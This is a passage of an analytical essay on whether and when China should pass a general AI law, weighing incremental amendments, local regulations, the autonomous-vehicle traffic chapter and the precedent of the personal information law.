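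Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, describe the model law as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft by Zhang's group as flexible and tiered. The model law's permit system fits that description, though version 2.0 narrowed the difference by exempting small providers from filing. The scholars' draft gives more space to users. If an AI decision significantly affected someone's interests, they could demand an explanation, and if AI alone had made the decision, they could reject it and have it made again with a human involved. The draft would also let developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differed from the material's original purpose and did not unreasonably harm the owner, though they would have to mark the source conspicuously.

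### Agreement and conflict with Zhou Hanhua

Both camps want the law to help the industry grow. Zhou Hui began his symposium paper by linking AI to new quality productive forces, the category in which Zhou Hanhua wants to place it, and said that legislation should remove constraints on development. In the same collection, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University argued that the law's first aim should be to promote innovation, and complained that academics often overlooked this. Zhou Hanhua also doesn't seem opposed to specialised regulators in principle. Shi recalls that Zhou Hanhua once argued for a new agency to protect personal data.

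The permits are the part of the model law that conflicts most sharply with Zhou's emphasis on repeal, because a company would need a new approval before beginning research on a listed product.

Content is another, in some ways deeper, point of conflict. Article 14 of version 1.0 applies core socialist values and a long list of banned content to the development, provision and use of AI in general. The model law would thus extend the kind of content management that Zhou Hanhua objects to into laboratories and factories, which the 2023 interim measures do not cover. The scholars' draft is easier to reconcile with his view because its general principles contain no such list.

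Zhou's classification of AI doesn't settle whether there should be a statute. Someone could accept his point about frontier technology and still support Lin Huanmin's proposal for a law of abstract rights and duties. Lin also asks how to position AI in law, and answers that an AI law should be both a technology law, which respects researchers' autonomy and removes barriers, and a law of applications, which deals with harm where people use AI.

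The two sides have hardly addressed each other in print. The Beihang symposium appeared before Zhou Hanhua's article, and Zhou names no opponents in his abstract. The only known direct reference is a footnote in Wang Yi's article. Wang groups Zhou with Zhang Linghan among scholars who would fit the law to AI's stage of development and first supply rules through a "small, fast and agile" (小快灵) approach. Wang cites a different scholar for the view that AI legislation should stay dispersed.

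Wang therefore seems to read Zhou's small steps as a way to begin, compatible with a general law later. This reading is plausible. However, the footnote also associates Zhou with low-ranking legislation, while his abstract calls for changes across whole branches of law, which would include statutes.

Wang also grants a point that helps Zhou's case, writing that the technology changes so quickly that nobody can yet tell which of its problems need a legal solution and which will disappear as it develops. Wang would therefore put only minimum requirements into the statute, while Zhou would take small steps.

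## When to legislate: the disputed points and the evidence

Chinese lawmakers have started doing some of what Zhou Hanhua recommended in 2024, though not necessarily because of his article. They have added AI to one existing statute and are adding it to another, while provinces and cities write their own AI regulations. The results so far are the best evidence on whether China needs a general AI law yet.

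### How far existing laws stretch

The change to the Cybersecurity Law was quick and minor. The NPCSC first reviewed the amending bill in September 2025, and by the second review in late October the drafters had added an article on AI. Wang Xiang, spokesman for the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission (its legal staff office), called it a provision of principle, according to Huanqiu's *网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). Wang said the article supports infrastructure building and research on AI theory and algorithms, and calls for better ethical norms, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety regulation.

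These provisions are instructions to the state. Wang mentioned no new duties for companies, rights for users or penalties. Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that the law's AI provisions were a solid legal basis for making the technology trustworthy and controllable. That seems generous, since it is hard to see how a court could use them to decide a case. They show that the legislature can add principles to an existing statute within weeks, while the draft AI law produced nothing in two years on the State Council's list.

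The draft road traffic law goes much further. The NPCSC gave it a first reading on 25 August 2026. Legislators had changed only individual clauses of the present law since it took effect in 2004, but the new draft has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. It defines them as cars that continuously perform every driving task within their design conditions. Such a car must pass a test of compliance with traffic rules and be registered before it goes on the road.

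Under the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, if a car runs a red light while driving itself, the police would raise the violation with the manufacturer or importer. A manufacturer that blamed something other than the self-driving function would have to prove it, according to Beijing News's *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (2026). A car that only assists its driver would be treated as an ordinary car.

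In China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), Zheng Zhifeng, who had suggested that a general AI law leave room for later statutes on such matters, explained why the chapter was needed. The present rules are based on a human driver and that driver's fault, so officials can't apply them directly to a car that drives itself. The legislature would have needed the chapter even with a general AI law, because a clause requiring AI to be safe doesn't specify whom a traffic officer should fine.

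The chapter still leaves much to other rules. The State Council would write the details of compulsory insurance. Yangtse Evening Post's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026) reported that manufacturers handling vehicle data would have to follow the Civil Code and the laws on data security, personal information and cybersecurity. The rule on violations determines who answers to the police, but not who compensates an injured pedestrian. In November the chairman of the carmaker Changan, also a delegate to the National People's Congress (NPC), was still asking for a system that assigns liability according to the level of automation.

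He was one of several delegates who told Legal Daily that they wanted a separate statute on autonomous vehicles. The newspaper's article, *多地加速推进自动驾驶专项立法* (2026), shows why, describing local regulations that define these vehicles differently. Shenzhen passed the first in 2022, and Beijing, Tianjin, Chongqing and others followed. Chongqing's regulation covers cars with either driver assistance or self-driving functions, while Tianjin's definition lists only the self-driving levels. Fu Zitang, a delegate and law professor, said that a national statute would help self-driving cars operate across regions, but that its drafters would have to keep it consistent with the new traffic chapter and at least five other laws.

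This supports Wang Yi's complaint that rules made field by field define the same thing differently. It is also evidence against the idea that legislating in small steps is quick, since four years passed between Shenzhen's regulation and the first reading of a national chapter, even though the industry's regulator, product and main danger were all fairly clear.

Local legislatures have also gone further than the national one on AI in general. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed regulations in 2022, mainly to get an industry started. By October 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had drafts at the first-reading stage, and Guangzhou's was approaching its third reading, according to Outlook Weekly's *AI立法地方探路* (2026). Each draft combines the national requirements on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling in one text. Some add new requirements,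 such as Jiangsu's that providers explain algorithmic decisions that may affect people's rights in medicine, finance, justice and public administration. Hangzhou's draft, which has been published for comment, aims to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.

Local rules can also produce the kind of feedback that Zhou's method depends on. When Shenzhen's legislature inspected how its 2022 regulation was working, it found that officials tended to announce possible uses of AI but put too few of them into operation. The city took up the legislature's recommendations in later policies. But a local regulation applies only in the place that made it, so a worker in Hangzhou might gain a protection that a worker in the next province lacks. The drafters and scholars who spoke to Outlook Weekly said that national law would have to settle liability, citizens' rights and governance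 across regions.

Training data is the clearest remaining gap. The lawyer Zeng Lin pointed out in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that the Copyright Law has no clause on training AI models. Judges can use the intellectual property clause in the 2023 measures on generative AI to help decide how much care a company should take, but they can't base a finding of infringement directly on it, because the measures are only ministry rules. Xinhua reported that the National Data Administration published draft opinions on 26 November 2026 with 12 measures on data for AI, including encouraging payment for data. Such opinions are policy and can't amend the Copyright Law.

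Zhou Hanhua's method would allow a copyright exception, but the legislature hasn't added one. Adding one doesn't strictly require a general law, though such a law might give lawmakers an occasion to act.

Overlapping requirements are harder to remove one statute at a time, because each agency controls its own procedure. In October 2026 Zhejiang University published another draft AI law written by scholars. Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on smaller firms. Local drafts that collect the existing requirements in one place may make them easier to find, but companies still have to meet them all.

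Academics disagree about what to conclude. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told Procuratorate Daily that China should pursue its aims within existing branches of law as far as possible, using the same four methods as Zhou Hanhua, and then repeat the cycle as results come in. Liu Yanhong of the China University of Political Science and Law thinks scattered legislation can't regulate AI's risks systematically, but that a unified law is unsuited to such a fast-developing technology, so she favours a "coordinated" model between the two. On the evidence so far, existing laws work well when a familiar regulator is dealing with a recognisable product, but they have done much less about problems common to many products.

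### The privacy law that took sixteen years

Several of the experts in Procuratorate Daily raised the Collingridge dilemma, an idea from the philosophy of technology. The state can easily steer a technology early on, before it can foresee the harm, but steering becomes difficult by the time the harm is plain. Zhou Hanhua encountered one version of this problem firsthand when China legislated on personal information.

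In his 2021 interview with DigiChina, Zhou said that his team finished its draft law in 2005 and published the research in three volumes the next year. He gave two reasons why the project stalled. A 2008 government reorganisation moved the work from an office under the State Council to a bureau inside a ministry, where it had less impetus. And before 2010, cloud computing and big data had only just emerged, so the misuse of personal information caused fewer problems than it did later.

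Lawmakers filled the gap piece by piece. They added crimes involving personal information to the Criminal Law in 2009. Officials issued draft guidelines in February 2011, when WilmerHale's *China Issues Draft Guidelines on Online Privacy* already noted the slow progress of a long-awaited law. The NPCSC issued a decision on online information in 2012, and consumers gained some protection in 2013. In 2015 the internet regulator announced new legislation without releasing a draft, according to National Law Review's *China's Internet Gatekeeper Announces Legislation to Enhance Personal Information Protection*.

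The first official draft of the Personal Information Protection Law came out in October 2020 (English translation in Creemers, Shi and Dudley 2020, *Translation*), and the law took effect on 1 November 2021. Graham Webster, introducing DigiChina's 2023 forum on the CASS model law, wrote that technology and law had changed too much by the late 2010s for the 2005 draft to be useful. He found little of that draft's content in the final law.

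One can read this as a case for patience. The 2005 draft would have required organisations to register before collecting or processing any personal data, according to Hunton's *privacy law for China*. Within ten years, nearly every shop that kept a customer list on a phone might have had to register. The later bill, as Zhou described it, let companies decide when to audit themselves and what to focus on, and put extra duties on the big platforms that other businesses rely on. Legislators could hardly have written the platform rule in 2005, when few people foresaw how important those platforms would become.

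But by Zhou's account, the 2005 draft stalled because an office lost its role and the subject was not yet pressing. Nobody seems to have weighed the draft and decided to wait, so the episode is weak evidence on whether officials can judge the right moment. A legislature that had passed the draft could also have amended it later. The European Union replaced its 1995 data protection directive with a new regulation, which applied from 2018, and Europeans had some protection in the meantime.

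Yao Xu of Fudan University is more pessimistic about revising laws. Yao told Southern People Weekly that many countries copied the EU's privacy regulation just as Europe was starting to see its faults, and then had little room to adjust. Yao also calls the EU's AI Act a cautionary example, because it will be extremely difficult to change later. But according to the same article, the EU proposed in 2025 to relax its restrictions on the use of training data, so large laws can still be revised, though slowly.

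Zhou gave some support to the other reading, that the delay left people exposed. He recalled Xu Yuyu, a girl from a poor family who died after fraudsters used her personal information to steal her college tuition money. He said misuse of personal information had grown to an "outrageous level" and, like pollution, could do irrevocable damage. He judged that the laws passed in the interim were either confined to particular sectors or too general to carry out.

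Xu's death doesn't prove that an earlier privacy law would have saved her, because fraud was already a crime. But a general law could have made organisations take better care of the personal data they held. On the whole, the harm from waiting is better documented than the harm China avoided by waiting. A short law passed around 2010 and revised later would probably have been better than either the 2005 draft or another decade of piecemeal rules.

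Zhou did not apply any of this to AI. When DigiChina asked him about AI rules, he said that law can't be too rigid in such advanced fields and that most legal researchers lack the expertise to evaluate algorithms. Still, his criticism of the interim privacy laws is much the same as Wang Yi's criticism of today's AI rules, and a supporter of a general AI law could fairly quote it against Zhou's 2024 article. Zhou could reply that personal information is much the same in a bank and a hospital, while a chatbot and a surgical robot have little in common, but he is not known to have done so.

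### What would show that the time is right

Officials who advise patience have said little about when it should end. In spring 2025, Zhou Guangquan said the legislature saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, but MLex's report of his statement includes no test for urgency. He also supported some AI legislation. A few weeks earlier he had called for better laws to promote self-driving cars, according to Tsinghua University's *聚焦2025全国两会* (2025), and the traffic chapter reached the NPCSC the following year. He may have wanted to deal with concrete problems first.

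Some of his fellow delegates considered a law more urgent than he did. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* cites a front-page Legal Daily report from June 2025 that several of them had proposed drafting an AI law.

A year later Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, published an article in *Studies on Intelligent Society*, based on a 2024 speech. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes the article as setting new priorities while keeping to earlier policy thinking. Wang's article appeared shortly before the State Council promised in May to speed up comprehensive legislation. It is weak evidence of how the legislature will respond to that promise, because Wang works in research and does not set the agenda.

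Zhi Zhenfeng has come closest to stating a test. In his July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, he said that the right time for a comprehensive law depends on three kinds of understanding. Lawmakers need to understand the inherent patterns of AI's development, know how industries use AI so that they can decide what to regulate and how strictly, and have a firm grasp of existing rules and regulatory practice. The English excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) omit all three.

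Anyone could check the last condition. A ministry could list every assessment and filing an AI company must complete, mark the duplicates and publish the result. Companies have filed nearly 800 models under the 2023 measures, according to figures Yao cites, so there is plenty of experience to study. The planning agency promised in November to review China's experience of governing AI, which suggests that some of this work is under way.

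How well regulators understand industries' use of AI can also be checked, but only one industry at a time. Regulators know a fair amount about self-driving cars after local regulations and a national pilot that began in 2024 with nine carmakers in seven cities. They can't know as much about uses that companies started selling this year. If a general law had to wait until officials understood every important use, new uses would keep delaying it.

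The condition about AI's inherent patterns is the main difficulty. Zhi doesn't say who would decide whether lawmakers understood these patterns, or on what evidence. Researchers who build AI systems disagree about where the technology is going, and a legislature is unlikely to settle the question. A strict reading of the condition would justify waiting indefinitely. Zhi probably doesn't intend that, since he expects a unified law eventually and wants legislators to act on urgent matters now. But without a test for when the condition is met, an official who preferred delay could cite it every year.

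All three conditions also concern what lawmakers know and leave out what happens to people in the meantime. The privacy law suggests that lawmakers should also ask whether the same harm keeps occurring in different sectors and whether existing law gives anyone the power to stop it. Courts and regulators could answer both questions from their own cases. If judges in several provinces couldn't tell whether a developer, a provider or a user should pay for the same kind of injury, that would be a reason to legislate on liability even if nobody could predict the next generation of models.

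Lawmakers could apply such tests to one subject at a time. Wen Yuheng, of the China University of Political Science and Law, told Outlook Weekly that some consensus has formed when local drafts handle similar risks in similar ways. By that standard, providers' duty to prevent illegal output looks ready for national law, but the clauses on an economy priced in tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, look premature. However, similar drafts are weaker evidence of consensus when drafters copy from one another, and most of these regulations have not taken effect yet.

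Dai Xin's proposal, made in the same Legal Daily interview as Zhi's, requires less foresight from lawmakers. He would concentrate on a framework that names the social values everyone in the industry must consider, and that states who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Lawmakers can decide which agency is responsible for a general-purpose model without knowing how AI will develop, but they have to get the ministries to agree. If this part of the law takes many more years, disagreement among the ministries will be a more likely explanation than the immaturity of the technology.
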